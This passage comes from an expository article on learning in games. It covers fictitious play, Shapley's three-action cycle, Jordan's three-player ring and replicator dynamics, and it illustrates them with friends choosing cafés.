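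Markakis and Santorinaios give a rate of order 1/(κT) after T rounds, where κ is a constant that depends on the game. With a fixed δ, the duality gap stops improving at about √(δ/κ), so δ has to shrink for play to get closer. The 1/T matches continuous fictitious play, but the proof has a weak point. It needs κ to be a lower bound, at every step, on the ratio of the best action's lead over the next best to the duality gap. But they define κ as the ratio's largest value, and near a tie the ratio can be almost zero.

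The experiments are better evidence for the method's speed. The gap fell like 1/T in rock-paper-scissors and roughly like n/T in random games with 50 and 500 actions per player. In a 50-action game, the method reached a gap of 10⁻⁴ in about 4 seconds, while ordinary fictitious play took about 195 seconds. The method is more a way to compute an equilibrium than a model of how people learn, because both players must take the same step, and finding that step requires both players' payoffs.

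## Shapley's three-action game

Game theorists once conjectured that the averages of fictitious play would reach equilibrium in every game, not only in zero-sum games. Lloyd Shapley gave a counterexample with three actions per player in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964). He thought fictitious play could fail only in games that mix coordination with competition. His example differs only slightly from matching pennies.

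### Ben stays one café ahead

The three cafés now form a circle, in which the Terrace follows the Harbour, the Garden follows the Terrace and the Harbour follows the Garden. Ana still earns 1 for meeting Ben. Ben now earns 1 only if he is exactly one café ahead of her, rather than whenever he avoids her.

| | Ben: H | Ben: T | Ben: G |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana: H** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ana: T** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
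| **Ana: G** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

The only equilibrium is for both players to visit each café with probability ⅓. If Ana never went to the Garden, Ben would never go to the Harbour, so Ana would not go there either and would always be at the Terrace. Ben would then always be at the Garden, and Ana would want to join him there, which contradicts the assumption that she never goes. By the same reasoning, she cannot leave out any other café. Since she visits all three, she must expect to earn the same at each, so Ben's probabilities must be equal. He therefore visits all three too, and for the same reason Ana's probabilities must be equal. Each of them earns ⅓ a round on average.

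Under best-response updating, play goes round six profiles. From (H, H) Ben moves ahead to the Terrace, Ana follows him there, Ben moves ahead to the Garden, and so on:

(H, H) → (H, T) → (T, T) → (T, G) → (G, G) → (G, H) → (H, H)

Every profile in this cycle gives one friend a payoff of 1 and the other 0. In the remaining three profiles, Ben is one café behind Ana, and both get 0.

### Why the runs keep growing

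Fictitious play follows the same cycle but stays at each profile for several rounds in a row. Ana goes to the café where Ben has spent the most time, and Ben goes to the café after the one where Ana has spent the most time. The analysis is easiest in continuous time, where each friend moves exactly when indifferent between staying and switching.

Let the runs at (H, H), (H, T), (T, T) and (T, G) have lengths r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄. Ana had moved from the Garden to the Harbour just before the first of them, so at that moment Ben had spent equal time at those two cafés. During the first run the Harbour pulled ahead of the Garden by r₁. The second run lasted until the Terrace caught up with the Harbour, so the Terrace was then also r₁ ahead of the Garden. The third run added r₃ to that lead. In the fourth run Ben is at the Garden, and Ana will not join him until he has made up the whole difference:

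$$r_4 = r_3 + r_1$$

The same reasoning applies to Ben's moves, so every run is as long as the previous run plus the run two before that. If each run is λ times as long as the last, then

$$\lambda^3 = \lambda^2 + 1$$

which gives λ ≈ 1.466. A full lap of six runs takes λ⁶ ≈ 9.9 times as long as the lap before. At the end of any run, that run alone accounts for 1 − 1/λ, or 32%, of all the time so far, so the averages can never settle.

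Matching pennies with two cafés has no third café with an old deficit to make up. When Ana moves to the Terrace, Ben has spent equal time at both cafés. He stays at the Terrace for a run of length r₃, then moves to the Harbour. She moves back once he has spent the same length of time there, so r₄ = r₃ and λ = 1. Because the runs stay the same length, each one changes the averages less as the history grows, and the averages converge.

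In discrete rounds the friends move slightly late, but the pattern is the same. If both start at the Harbour and stay put when tied, the first six runs last 1, 2, 4, 7, 12 and 19 rounds. The next lap is:

| Profile | Length of run | Rounds so far | Ana's share of visits (H, T, G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (H, H) | 29 | 74 | 0.43, 0.15, 0.42 |
| (H, T) | 44 | 118 | 0.64, 0.09, 0.26 |
| (T, T) | 66 | 184 | 0.41, 0.42, 0.17 |
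| (T, G) | 98 | 282 | 0.27, 0.62, 0.11 |
| (G, G) | 145 | 427 | 0.18, 0.41, 0.41 |
| (G, H) | 214 | 641 | 0.12, 0.27, 0.61 |

Shapley proved non-convergence for a whole class of payoffs. Suppose Ana earns *a* for a meeting, *b* if Ben is one café ahead and *c* if he is one behind, with *a* > *b* > *c*. During a run at (H, H), her total for the Harbour gains *a* − *c* a round on her total for the Terrace. In the next run, at (H, T), the Terrace regains only *a* − *b* a round. The second run must therefore last at least (*a* − *c*)/(*a* − *b*) times as long as the first, and this ratio is greater than 1. A similar bound holds for Ben, who likes being one ahead best, a meeting second and being one behind least. The runs therefore grow exponentially however the players break ties, and also if they alternate moves or play in continuous time. In the table above, *b* and *c* are both 0, so the bound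 is 1 and only the fuller calculation proves growth.

*Fictitious Play and No-Cycling Conditions* (Monderer and Sela, 1997) gives a much shorter proof. It uses their improvement principle, which says that, barring ties, a player in a two-player game switches only to an action that does better against the opponent's current action. Suppose Ana earns 3 for a meeting, 2 if Ben is one ahead and 0 if he is one behind, so that she earns 5/3 in equilibrium. Now suppose she can also stay at home for a sure 1.8. On the cycle she always earns 2 or 3, so by the improvement principle she never stays at home, and play continues as if she could not. But if Ben's averages approached one third each, staying at home would become her best response and she would switch to it. The averages therefore cannot approach equilibrium.

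### Better paid than at equilibrium

Both friends earn more by going round the cycle than they would at equilibrium. Their payoffs total 1 in every round, compared with ⅔ at equilibrium. Ana earns in the runs where they meet and Ben earns in the others, so each one's average payoff moves between about 0.41 and 0.59, always above the ⅓ each would earn at equilibrium.

Both friends' average regret goes to zero in this game too. As in zero-sum games, only late switches add to regret, and they become rare enough that their effect on the average disappears. The joint frequencies of play thus approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, while each player's own frequencies stay away from the Nash equilibrium. *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2022) simulated Shapley's game for 10,000 rounds. The sum of the players' best payoffs against each other's average strategy settled within the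 first 2,000 rounds. The payoff the average strategies would earn against each other kept fluctuating, as did the gap between the two quantities.

### The Shapley polygon and the replicator dynamic

The averages approach a closed loop called the Shapley polygon. It has six straight sides, one for each profile, and six corners, one for each switch. When Ana is about to switch, her shares of time at the three cafés are about 0.594, 0.277 and 0.129, in proportion to λ⁴, λ² and 1. Ben has spent 0.406 of his time at each of the two cafés she is choosing between and 0.189 at the third. When Ben is about to switch, the roles are reversed. For the payoffs in the table, Sparrow and colleagues proved that the continuous dynamic approaches this loop from every starting point outside a set of measure zero.

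The replicator dynamic changes probabilities smoothly, but its time averages approach the same polygon in Shapley's game, as Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer (1995) proved in *Fictitious play, Shapley polygons, and the replicator equation*. They proved the same for a version of rock-paper-scissors and for Jordan's game, the three-player counterpart. The current strategies, meanwhile, come ever closer to one pure profile of the cycle, stay near it for a long time, then move quickly to the next and stay there longer.

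Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat explain much of the agreement in *Time average replicator and best reply dynamics*. A player who follows the replicator dynamic chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its total payoff so far. Total payoff is average payoff multiplied by time, so a fixed difference in average payoffs produces a growing difference in totals. Once one café's total is 20 higher than another's, the player is nearly 500 million (e²⁰) times as likely to choose it. Her current strategy is therefore close to a best response to her opponent's average strategy, and gets closer over time, so her own average strategy follows a slightly disturbed version of the continuous best-response dynamic.

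Their theorem narrows down where the averages can end up but does not always leave a single possibility. In the version of rock-paper-scissors that has a Shapley polygon, it leaves two, the polygon and the equilibrium. Only a direct argument like Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer's shows that the averages end up at the polygon on most paths.

The discrete rule does no better. Daskalakis, Frongillo and colleagues, in *On Learning Algorithms for Nash Equilibria*, proved that in Shapley's game multiplicative weights with a constant learning rate generally drives the averages away from equilibrium exponentially fast. They obtained results of this kind whether players see the expected payoff of each action, what each action would have earned against the opponent's actual choice, or only their own payoff. In the first setting, however, even the players' current strategies converge to the equilibrium if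 both learn at the same moderate rate and Ben's starting probabilities are Ana's shifted one café back. Almost no starting point has exactly this shift.

Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins (2008), in *Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria*, proposed the polygon's time average as a prediction of how people behave in such games.

### One random start in three

In *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, Ganzfried (2022) reports that fictitious play can apparently settle down in Shapley's game when it starts from random mixtures. In his version, a player earns 2, 1 or 0 in the order of preference that Shapley assumed, and each player's starting mixture counts as one round of history. Of 100,000 random starts, 33,403 led within 100,000 rounds to averages from which neither player could gain more than 0.0001 by deviating. Every start from pure actions failed to do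 so. After a million rounds from one of these starts, one player's average put 82% on a single action.

The proportion of one third comes from the friends' first choices. These are best responses to two independent random mixtures, so Ben's first choice is equally likely to be one café ahead of Ana's, the same as hers or one behind. In the first two cases they are on the cycle, and the improvement principle keeps them there forever. In the third case, say at (H, G), both want to move. Ana goes to the Garden to meet Ben while Ben goes to the Terrace to get ahead of her, so he is one café behind again. They then move to (T, H) and back to (H, G), and keep repeating these three profiles. Each friend visits each café in exactly a third of the rounds, so the averages converge.

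However, both earn 0 in each of these rounds, while each would earn 1 at the equilibrium. This is the miscoordination trap again. Ganzfried's purpose is to compute the equilibrium, and random restarts do this with little computation, but the result gives no reason to expect that learners would play it. The trap also requires both friends to move at the same instant every time, and in continuous time this happens from almost no starting point.

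### More conflict brings chaos

Sparrow and colleagues vary the mix of coordination and competition that Shapley remarked on, using a number β between −1 and 1. Ana also earns β when Ben is one café behind her, and Ben earns −β when they meet. The original game has β = 0, and a higher β makes the players' interests more opposed.

Shapley's cycle is stable while β is below (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618. The polygon shrinks as β approaches this value and disappears when β reaches it. At that value, rescaling Ben's payoffs turns the game into a zero-sum game, and all paths lead to the equilibrium. Between 0.618 and about 0.915, play becomes chaotic, with players switching back and forth a huge number of times. Above 0.915, most play settles into a different six-profile cycle, in which each friend tries to be one café ahead of the other.

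In this family, play converges only at the point where the players' interests are exactly opposed. On either side of that point, it cycles or becomes chaotic.

### Which two-player games are safe

Shapley's game is of the smallest size at which two players can fail in this way. Koichi Miyasawa proved in 1961 that fictitious play converges in every game with two actions per player if players break ties by a particular rule. Without such a rule, play can fail to converge, but only in games where a player has two actions with equal payoffs against the same opposing action. Monderer and Sela proved convergence in continuous time for games without such ties where one player has two actions and the other has three. Berger (2003), in *Fictitious Play in 2×n Games*, extended this to any number of actions for the second player.

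Berger's proof represents play as a point moving in the plane. Suppose Ana chooses between two cafés and Ben has any number of actions. The point's horizontal position is Ana's share of time at the Harbour, and its vertical position is the Harbour's payoff advantage, given Ben's record. When the point is above the horizontal axis, Ana goes to the Harbour and the point moves right. When it is below, the point moves left. It therefore circles clockwise, and its path cannot cross itself, so if play did not converge, the path would have to approach a closed loop. Berger then uses similar triangles to show that a loop with six or more sides would imply a loop with two fewer, and so eventually one with four sides, which is impossible.

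The proof is for continuous time. Berger says that it extends to discrete rounds through a tedious calculation, which he omits. When both players have three or more actions, convergence is still guaranteed in some classes of games, including zero-sum games, potential games and games solvable by repeatedly eliminating dominated actions.

Outside such classes, long cycles tend to prevent convergence. Krishna and Sjöström (1995), in *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play*, proved that for almost all payoffs, continuous fictitious play cannot converge in a repeating cycle to a mixed equilibrium in which both players use more than two actions. They express the run lengths in each cycle as a matrix times the run lengths in the previous cycle. The nonzero eigenvalues of this matrix, which act as growth factors, multiply to 1. If any of them is smaller than 1 in absolute value, another must be larger,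 and the runs then grow exponentially.

The equation λ³ = λ² + 1 shows the same balance. Besides 1.466, it has two complex solutions of size 0.826, and the three sizes multiply to 1. In matching pennies the only factor is 1. Longer cycles can also have only factors of size 1, as may happen in zero-sum games, but a small change in the payoffs usually gives some factors a different size. The theorem allows convergence without a repeating pattern, which Sparrow and colleagues found at β = 0.618.

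### A test for stable cycles

These results leave open which cycles players will end up following. Biggar and Papadimitriou answered this for games with any number of players in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (February 2026). They call a cycle stable if play from a whole region of starting points follows it and approaches the same limit.

Their test tracks the total payoff that every action of every player would have earned so far. During a run, each total grows at a constant rate. The run ends when the total for some player's next action catches up with the total for her current one. The time this takes is the current action's lead divided by the rate at which the next action gains on it, so the totals at the end of a run are a fixed matrix multiplied by the totals at the start. Multiplying these matrices in order gives one matrix for the whole lap.

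The cycle is stable if this matrix has a single real eigenvalue larger in absolute value than all others, and if play starting from its eigenvector visits the profiles in the right order and spends positive time at each. That eigenvalue is then greater than 1. For Shapley's cycle it is 9.9, so each lap lasts 9.9 times as long as the one before. The matrix has one row for each action in the game, so a computer can run the test in polynomial time. The test applies to a known cycle, and finding a candidate may be much harder, since a repeating pattern can be very long and visit the same profile several times.

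Biggar and Papadimitriou also prove that a cycle is stable under the best-response dynamic exactly when it is stable under the replicator dynamic. On a stable cycle the totals grow without limit, so the replicator player ends up playing almost exactly like one who always chooses the best action, as in the argument of Hofbauer and colleagues. What Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer observed in three games therefore holds for stable cycles in general.

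Their third theorem does not depend on the payoff numbers. If a cycle in the preference graph is a sink equilibrium, meaning that no arrow leaves it, then it attracts all nearby play under the replicator dynamic. If it has more than four profiles, it is also stable in the sense above. Play cannot leave such a cycle, and the runs must grow because each one has to make up deficits from earlier runs, as Ana's fourth run made up r₁ on top of r₃. In a cycle of four profiles, the runs do not grow, and nearby play can follow infinitely many different loops, as it does under the replicator dynamic in matching pennies.

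With Shapley's strict rankings, his six profiles form a sink equilibrium, so the theorem covers every game in his class. The version with payoffs of only 1 and 0 has ties, which the theorem does not allow. For example, Ben loses nothing by moving to the Garden at (H, H), so an arrow leaves the cycle there. The cycle is stable in that game too, but the proof has to use the payoffs.

### How common such cycles are

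Shapley's structure is rare among games with three actions per player whose payoffs are drawn independently at random. Whether a game has it depends on how Ana ranks her three cafés for each choice by Ben, and how Ben ranks his for each choice by Ana. Each of these six rankings has six possible orders, which gives 6⁶ = 46,656 combinations. Twelve of them, or one in 3,888, form Shapley's cycle under some labelling of the cafés.

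Larger games often contain cycles of best responses. Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, counted them in random games where both players have *n* actions and take turns to best-respond. When *n* is large, the expected number of cycles in which each player uses ℓ actions is about 1/ℓ, as long as ℓ is small. A large random game has on average about one pure equilibrium (ℓ = 1), half a cycle like that of matching pennies (ℓ = 2) and a third of a cycle like Shapley's (ℓ = 3). The expected total grows like half the natural logarithm of *n*, so it is only three or four even with 1,000 actions each. In the longest cycle, each player uses on the order of √n actions.

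These counts overstate how often fictitious play fails to converge. A best-response cycle need not be a sink equilibrium, because a player may gain from a move other than her best response. A player who responds to the whole history may make that move. Karelas and colleagues find as many cycles in random zero-sum games as in games with independent payoffs, although the action frequencies in fictitious play converge in every zero-sum game.

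Even so, a game's best-response cycles predicted whether learning converged in simulations by Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), according to Karelas and colleagues' summary. *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* tested several learning rules, including fictitious play, reinforcement learning and the replicator dynamic, in random two-player games that ranged from zero-sum to common-interest. For the replicator dynamic, a run counted as convergent only if each player's most likely action kept gaining probability, and all the others kept losing it, throughout the last fifth of the run. A player who circles a mixed equilibrium fails this test even if the average frequencies of her actions converge, so matching pennies counts as a failure alongside Shapley's game.

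## Jordan's three-player game

In a two-player game, fictitious play can fail as it does in Shapley's game only if each player has at least three actions, but in a three-player game it can fail with two actions each. The standard example is a three-player version of matching pennies, which the economist James Jordan introduced in 1993 in *Three Problems in Learning Mixed-Strategy Equilibria*.

### Three friends in a ring

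Jordan's game is the one-way ring of anticoordinators in which Ana avoids Ben, Ben avoids Cleo and Cleo avoids Ana. Each earns 1 for being at a different café from the person they are avoiding and 0 otherwise.

Jordan's own version has two coordinators and one anticoordinator, but it is the same game with the labels H and T swapped for Ben alone. Ana wanted to differ from Ben, so after the swap she wants to show the same letter as him. Ben wanted to differ from Cleo, so he now wants to show the same letter as her. Cleo's payoff does not involve Ben, so she still wants to differ from Ana.

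Renaming one person's actions in a ring always changes two people's types, that person's and that of whoever cares about them. The number of anticoordinators can therefore change only by two or not at all, so it stays odd or stays even. A ring of any length with an odd number of anticoordinators has no pure equilibrium, so somebody always wants to move. To see why, suppose everyone is satisfied and we go round the ring from Ana, moving from each person to the one they care about. The café changes at every anticoordinator and stays the same at every coordinator. Since we end back at Ana's café, the number of changes, and so of anticoordinators, must be even. When it is even, there are exactly two pure equilibria, one for each café Ana might be in. The two-player games follow the same rule, since matching pennies has one anticoordinator and the other two games have none or two.

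*Poincaré-Bendixson Limit Sets in Multi-Agent Learning* (2021) calls such rings cyclic games and considers larger networks in which each player's payoff depends on at most one other player. A connected network of this kind contains at most one ring. Players outside the ring respond to it, directly or through others, but do not affect it, so the parity of the ring determines whether the whole network has a pure equilibrium.

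With three anticoordinators, the only equilibrium is for everyone to toss a fair coin. If Ana always went to the same café, Cleo would always go to the other one, Ben would always go to Ana's café to avoid Cleo, and Ana would then want to switch. The same argument applies to Ben and Cleo, so all three must randomise. Each will do so only if the person they want to avoid is equally likely to be at either café.

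Under best-response updating, play goes round six profiles, written in the order Ana, Ben, Cleo:

(H, T, T) → (H, H, T) → (T, H, T) → (T, H, H) → (T, T, H) → (H, T, H) → (H, T, T)

At each of the six profiles in the cycle, exactly one friend wants to move, and the move upsets the person who cares about that friend. In the other two profiles, all three are at the same café and everyone wants to move. Any single move from there leads into the cycle, and no improving move leads back out, so the cycle is the game's only sink equilibrium. Biggar and Papadimitriou point out that this is the smallest game, with any number of players, whose sink equilibrium is a cycle of more than four profiles. Anyone who moves during a cycle must return to their original action, which takes at least two moves, so three people need at least six.

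### Runs that grow by the golden ratio

The method that gave the run lengths in Shapley's game is even simpler here. Under fictitious play in continuous time, Ana moves whenever Ben has spent equal time at the two cafés. Suppose that Ben moves to the Harbour at the start of run 1 and Ana leaves the Harbour at the end of it. Ben's times are then equal. He stays at the Harbour during runs 2 and 3 and is at the Terrace during run 4, and Ana will not move again until run 4 has made up the difference:

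$$r_4 = r_3 + r_2$$

Each run is as long as the previous two together, as in the Fibonacci sequence. If each run is λ times as long as the one before, then

$$\lambda^2 = \lambda + 1$$

so λ is the golden ratio, about 1.618. In Shapley's game it was 1.466. A lap of six runs takes about 17.9 times as long as the previous lap.

In discrete rounds the friends switch slightly late. If they start at (H, T, T) and stay put when tied, the first six runs last 1, 2, 4, 8, 14 and 24 rounds, and from the fourth run on, each is the sum of the previous two plus 2. The second lap is:

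| Profile | Length of run | Rounds so far | Share of visits to the Harbour (Ana, Ben, Cleo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (H, T, T) | 40 | 93 | 0.72, 0.15, 0.49 |
| (H, H, T) | 66 | 159 | 0.84, 0.50, 0.29 |
| (T, H, T) | 108 | 267 | 0.50, 0.70, 0.17 |
| (T, H, H) | 176 | 443 | 0.30, 0.82, 0.50 |
| (T, T, H) | 286 | 729 | 0.18, 0.50, 0.70 |
| (H, T, H) | 464 | 1,193 | 0.50, 0.31, 0.81 |

Each friend's share keeps swinging between about 0.19 and 0.81. But two of the three friends are satisfied in every round, so their payoffs total 2, compared with 1.5 at equilibrium.

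Longer rings are even less stable. In a ring of n people with an odd number of anticoordinators, play can follow a cycle of 2n profiles in which one person at a time is dissatisfied. Each run is then as long as the previous n − 1 runs combined. With two people, the game is matching pennies, where λ = 1 and the runs stay the same length. With four people, λ is 1.84, and it approaches 2 as the ring grows.

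Jordan used the three-player game to illustrate the last of the three problems in his title. One problem is that players' expectations may converge to a mixed equilibrium while their actions do not, as with fictitious play in matching pennies. Another is that each player's frequencies may match the equilibrium although the players' choices are correlated, as in the miscoordination trap. The last problem is the most serious because even the expectations fail to converge. Jordan showed that the game's only equilibrium is locally unstable for Bayesian players, who start with a prior belief about the others and update it as they observe play.

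Earlier proofs for this game relied on special payoffs, such as 0 and 1. Biggar and Papadimitriou proved a theorem about cycles that no arrow leaves, and it covers every choice of payoffs that gives the same preference graph.

### When cycling pays better than equilibrium

Kleinberg, Ligett and colleagues studied the ring with unequal payoffs in *Beyond the Nash Equilibrium Barrier* (2011), apparently without knowing of Jordan's paper. In the café example, a friend who avoids the person they care about gets 1 at the Harbour and M at the Terrace, where M is at least 1. A friend at the same café as that person still gets 0. The preference graph is the same as before, so the six-profile cycle is too.

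Let x, y and z be the probabilities that Ana, Ben and Cleo go to the Harbour. Ana expects 1 − y from the Harbour and My from the Terrace. The difference is 1 − (M+1)y, and the replicator equations are

$$\dot{x} = x(1-x)\big(1-(M+1)y\big)$$
$$\dot{y} = y(1-y)\big(1-(M+1)z\big)$$
$$\dot{z} = z(1-z)\big(1-(M+1)x\big)$$

At equilibrium each friend goes to the Harbour with probability 1/(M+1) and earns M/(M+1). Their total payoff, which economists call welfare, is 3M/(M+1), which is below 3 however large M is. On the cycle the three friends earn 0, 1 and M in some order, so their total payoff is M + 1. For M = 9, the total is 10 on the cycle and 2.7 at equilibrium.

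The reason for the difference is visible in a formula for the expected total:

$$W = (M+1)\big[1 - xyz - (1-x)(1-y)(1-z)\big]$$

The bracket is the probability that the friends are not all at the same café. In equilibrium with M = 9, each friend goes to the Terrace 90% of the time, so all three meet there and earn nothing in 73% of rounds, whereas on the cycle they are never all at the same café.

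Best-response updating reaches the cycle. Kleinberg and colleagues wanted to know whether the good outcome depended on such short-sighted behaviour, so they analysed the replicator dynamic, which has no regret in the long run. They proved that if M is at least 7, total payoff approaches M + 1 from every fully mixed start except those where x = y = z.

The exceptions are so few because of how errors behave near the equilibrium. If all three probabilities are too high by the same small amount, each friend moves back toward the Terrace and the error shrinks at rate M/(M+1). Errors that add up to zero rotate among the friends and grow at half that rate. For M = 9, the rates are 0.9 and 0.45. Unless the friends start with identical probabilities, part of the error grows, so play cannot converge to the equilibrium.

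This local argument does not show where play goes next. The rest of the proof has to track play through the whole space, and it uses different quantities in different places. While total payoff is at or below its equilibrium value, it always rises, except at the equilibrium itself. Play therefore passes that value and never returns below it. Beyond it, total payoff can fall at times, so Kleinberg and colleagues turn to the product

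$$P = x^M(1-x)\; y^M(1-y)\; z^M(1-z)$$

whose logarithm changes at the rate 3M − (M+1)W. This is negative exactly when W is above 3M/(M+1). In matching pennies a similar product stayed constant and kept play on a closed loop. Here it shrinks to zero, which forces play toward the boundary, where at least one friend is almost certain of going to a particular café.

The last step is to show that play goes round the cycle and does not stop elsewhere on the boundary. Whether a friend's probability of going to the Harbour is above or below 1/(M+1) determines whether the friend who cares about them is becoming more or less likely to go there. Once some probabilities are above 1/(M+1) and others below, they cycle through six such patterns in a fixed order. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the smallest of the three probabilities, measured each time the pattern changes, falls from one change to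 the next and tends to zero. The largest tends to one. One friend is then almost certainly at the Harbour and another at the Terrace, so the total payoff approaches M + 1 wherever the third goes.

### Equilibrium as a prediction

Economists and computer scientists often measure how much a group loses through selfish behaviour by comparing the best possible total payoff with the total at equilibrium. By this measure, the friends would lose almost three-quarters of what they could earn when M = 9, but learners who follow the replicator dynamic lose almost nothing. The game has only one equilibrium, so the usual problem of not knowing which of several to expect does not arise. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that one should analyse the behaviour of learners directly, and Christos Papadimitriou and Georgios Piliouras later proposed treating the stable outcomes of such dynamics as the meaning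 of a game.

There is a strong case against equilibrium in this game, but the friends' high total payoff is split unevenly. With M = 9, the run-length method shows that the runs with two friends at the Terrace are by far the longest, and each is about ten times as long as the previous one of its kind. When such a run ends, it makes up 89% of the time so far, and one friend has averaged about 8.1, another 1.0 and the third 0.9. A different friend does best in each long run, but the wait for a turn also grows tenfold. Still, nobody does worse in the long run than the 0.9 they would earn at equilibrium, because the better of the two cafés always pays at least 0.9 against the other person's record and the friends' average regret goes to zero.

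Kleinberg and colleagues describe a correlated equilibrium in which a mediator divides the same total fairly by picking one friend at random to go to the Harbour and sending the other two to the Terrace. Each friend then expects (M+1)/3, or 3.33 for M = 9. Friends who take turns best-responding at a steady pace also average 3.33 each, because all the runs then have the same length.

Cycling can also leave players worse off than equilibrium. Let M = 1 again, and suppose that each friend also loses K whenever the other two are at different cafés. Nobody can affect their own loss, so the incentives, the equilibrium and the cycle stay the same. Two of the three pairs are apart at every profile of the cycle, so the total there is 2 − 2K, compared with 1.5 − 1.5K at equilibrium. If K is above 1, the friends do worse on the cycle. Michel Goemans, Vahab Mirrokni and Adrian Vetta, who introduced sink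 equilibria, had already found games in which these are far worse than every Nash equilibrium. Together with the 2011 result, their games show that the equilibrium total can be far too high or far too low as an estimate of what players get.

The result also depends on the learning rule. Kleinberg and colleagues note that one can design no-regret rules whose play converges to any chosen correlated equilibrium, so the no-regret property alone does not lead players to the cycle. Jordan's game later became the basis for an impossibility theorem about a wide class of uncoupled rules, but the theorem still allows for rules that reach the equilibrium.

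### Friends and foes

In a ring each person cares about one other, who does not care back. Nagarajan, Mohamed and Piliouras (2018), in *Three Body Problems in Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, looked at triangles in which every pair interacts in both directions. Two friends always receive the same payoff from their interaction, while with two foes one person's gain is the other's loss. Each player has two actions and uses the same action with both of the others. There are four kinds of triangle:

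| Relations | Behaviour under the replicator dynamic |
|---|---|
| Three friendships | Total payoff rises until play settles, typically at a pure equilibrium |
| Two friendships, one feud | Play settles, follows closed loops or approaches a cycle on the boundary, depending on the payoffs |
| One friendship, two feuds | In simulations, play cycles if the friendship is weak and settles if it is strong |
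| Three feuds | Closed loops if some equilibrium is fully mixed, otherwise play approaches the boundary |

Suppose that all three are foes, that Ana chases both Ben and Cleo, and that Ben chases Cleo. Every pair plays matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1. The log-odds of going to the Harbour then change at the rates

- Ana: (4y − 2) + (4z − 2)
- Ben: −(4x − 2) + (4z − 2)
- Cleo: −(4x − 2) − (4y − 2)

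Ana's rate minus Ben's plus Cleo's is zero, so the same combination of their log-odds never changes, which confines play to a surface. A continuous path on such a surface cannot be chaotic, and Nagarajan and colleagues prove that play here returns exactly to its starting point repeatedly. The equilibria are all the mixtures with x = z and y = 1 − x, which form a line, and the time averages in their simulations lie on it. Raising a single payoff in one pair by 10% was enough to make the fully mixed equilibria disappear, and play then moved to the boundary.

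With one friendship and two feuds, the two friends act as a team against the third player. Suppose Ana chases Ben and Cleo, who are friends and gain s from being together and lose s from being apart. In the simulations with s = 0.2, the friends' probabilities became equal. Ana and the team then took turns responding to each other, as in matching pennies, but play spiralled out to the boundary instead of circling at a constant distance. It moved outward because each friend also follows the other's latest move. With s = 5, play settled. Once s is above 1, a friend loses less by staying with the other friend and Ana than by leaving alone, so a pure equilibrium exists with all three at the same café.

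Nagarajan and colleagues found no chaos in any of the triangles. The replicator dynamic can be chaotic with four or more independent probabilities, but a triangle of players with two actions each has only three.

### Three players and many actions

In the ring and the triangles, a player's payoff is a sum over pairs, so the effect of one opponent's choice never depends on what another opponent does. Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe (2024), in *Nash Equilibrium and Learning Dynamics in Three-Player Matching m-Action Games*, drop this restriction. Three players each choose one of m actions, say cafés. If exactly two are at the same café, one of them wins: Ana beats Ben, Ben beats Cleo and Cleo beats Ana. A player who is alone gets a payoff between the winner's and the loser's, and so does each player if all three meet. Fujimoto and colleagues give the example of three insect species competing for patches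 of territory. Japanese honeybees defeat Japanese hornets, the hornets defeat European honeybees, and European honeybees defeat Japanese honeybees.

Three numbers determine how the players learn:

- α, the payoff when all three meet minus the payoff for being alone, is the force of synchronisation.
- β, the winner's payoff minus the loser's, is the force of rotation.
- γ, the winner's and loser's payoffs together minus twice the payoff for being alone, is the force that makes players seek or avoid competition.

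With two cafés γ drops out, because three people cannot all be alone. Ana's replicator equation becomes

$$\dot{x} = x(1-x)\left[\alpha(y+z-1) + \beta(y-z)\right]$$

and the other two have the same form. The β term makes her chase Ben and flee Cleo. The α term makes her join the others or avoid them, according to its sign. Jordan's game lies at one edge of this family. If α equalled −β, the bracket would reduce to β(1 − 2z) and Ana would care only about avoiding Cleo, which is the ring of three anticoordinators. If α equalled β, she would care only about matching Ben, and all three would be coordinators. The payoff assumptions keep α strictly between these two values.

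Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the probability of all three meeting always rises if α is positive and falls if α is negative, except at the fair-coin equilibrium. With a positive α, play almost always ends with all three at one café. With α = 0, play follows closed loops, and every profile in which the three use the same mixture is an equilibrium. With a negative α, play approaches the six profiles of Jordan's cycle. Even the slightest preference for being alone over a meeting of all three therefore prevents play from reaching the fair-coin equilibrium from almost every start.

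With three cafés, γ also matters. In simulations with a positive γ, the players stopped using one café and then behaved as in the two-café game, including the six-profile cycle when α was negative. With a negative γ, they spread out over the cafés. When γ was negative and α positive, the two had opposing effects. In the simulation shown, the players first moved apart and later came together, but whether they do so depends on where they start.

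For any number of actions, all three players use the same mixture in every equilibrium, and choosing uniformly at random is always an equilibrium. When γ = 0 and α is negative, it is the only equilibrium, and the probability that all three meet still falls steadily. The instability that Jordan found with two actions therefore remains when there are more.

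## Variations on Jordan's game, and the limits of learning without others' payoffs

Fictitious play and the replicator dynamic both fail to converge to the equilibrium of Jordan's game, and in both, each player adjusts without using the others' payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, called such rules uncoupled and proved that this restriction on information is enough to cause the failure. Earlier impossibility results, from Shapley's onwards, had assumed that players move roughly towards higher payoffs. The 2003 theorem drops that assumption, so it also covers players who do not respond sensibly to their payoffs.

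In continuous time, an uncoupled rule has the form

$$\dot{x}_i = F_i(x;\, u_i)$$

where x lists the current mixed strategies of all players and $u_i$ is player i's own payoff function. Without the restriction, convergence is trivial in a game with a single equilibrium x*, because the rule ẋ = x* − x moves everybody straight there. Ana cannot follow this rule in Jordan's game, because her part of x* depends on payoffs that only Cleo knows.

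### Neighbours of Jordan's game

Ana still wants to avoid Ben, Ben wants to avoid Cleo, and Cleo wants to avoid Ana. A friend who fails earns 0, and a friend who succeeds at the Terrace earns 1, as before. But succeeding at the Harbour now earns Ana a₁, Ben a₂ and Cleo a₃, where all three numbers are close to 1. Jordan's game is the case where all three equal 1.

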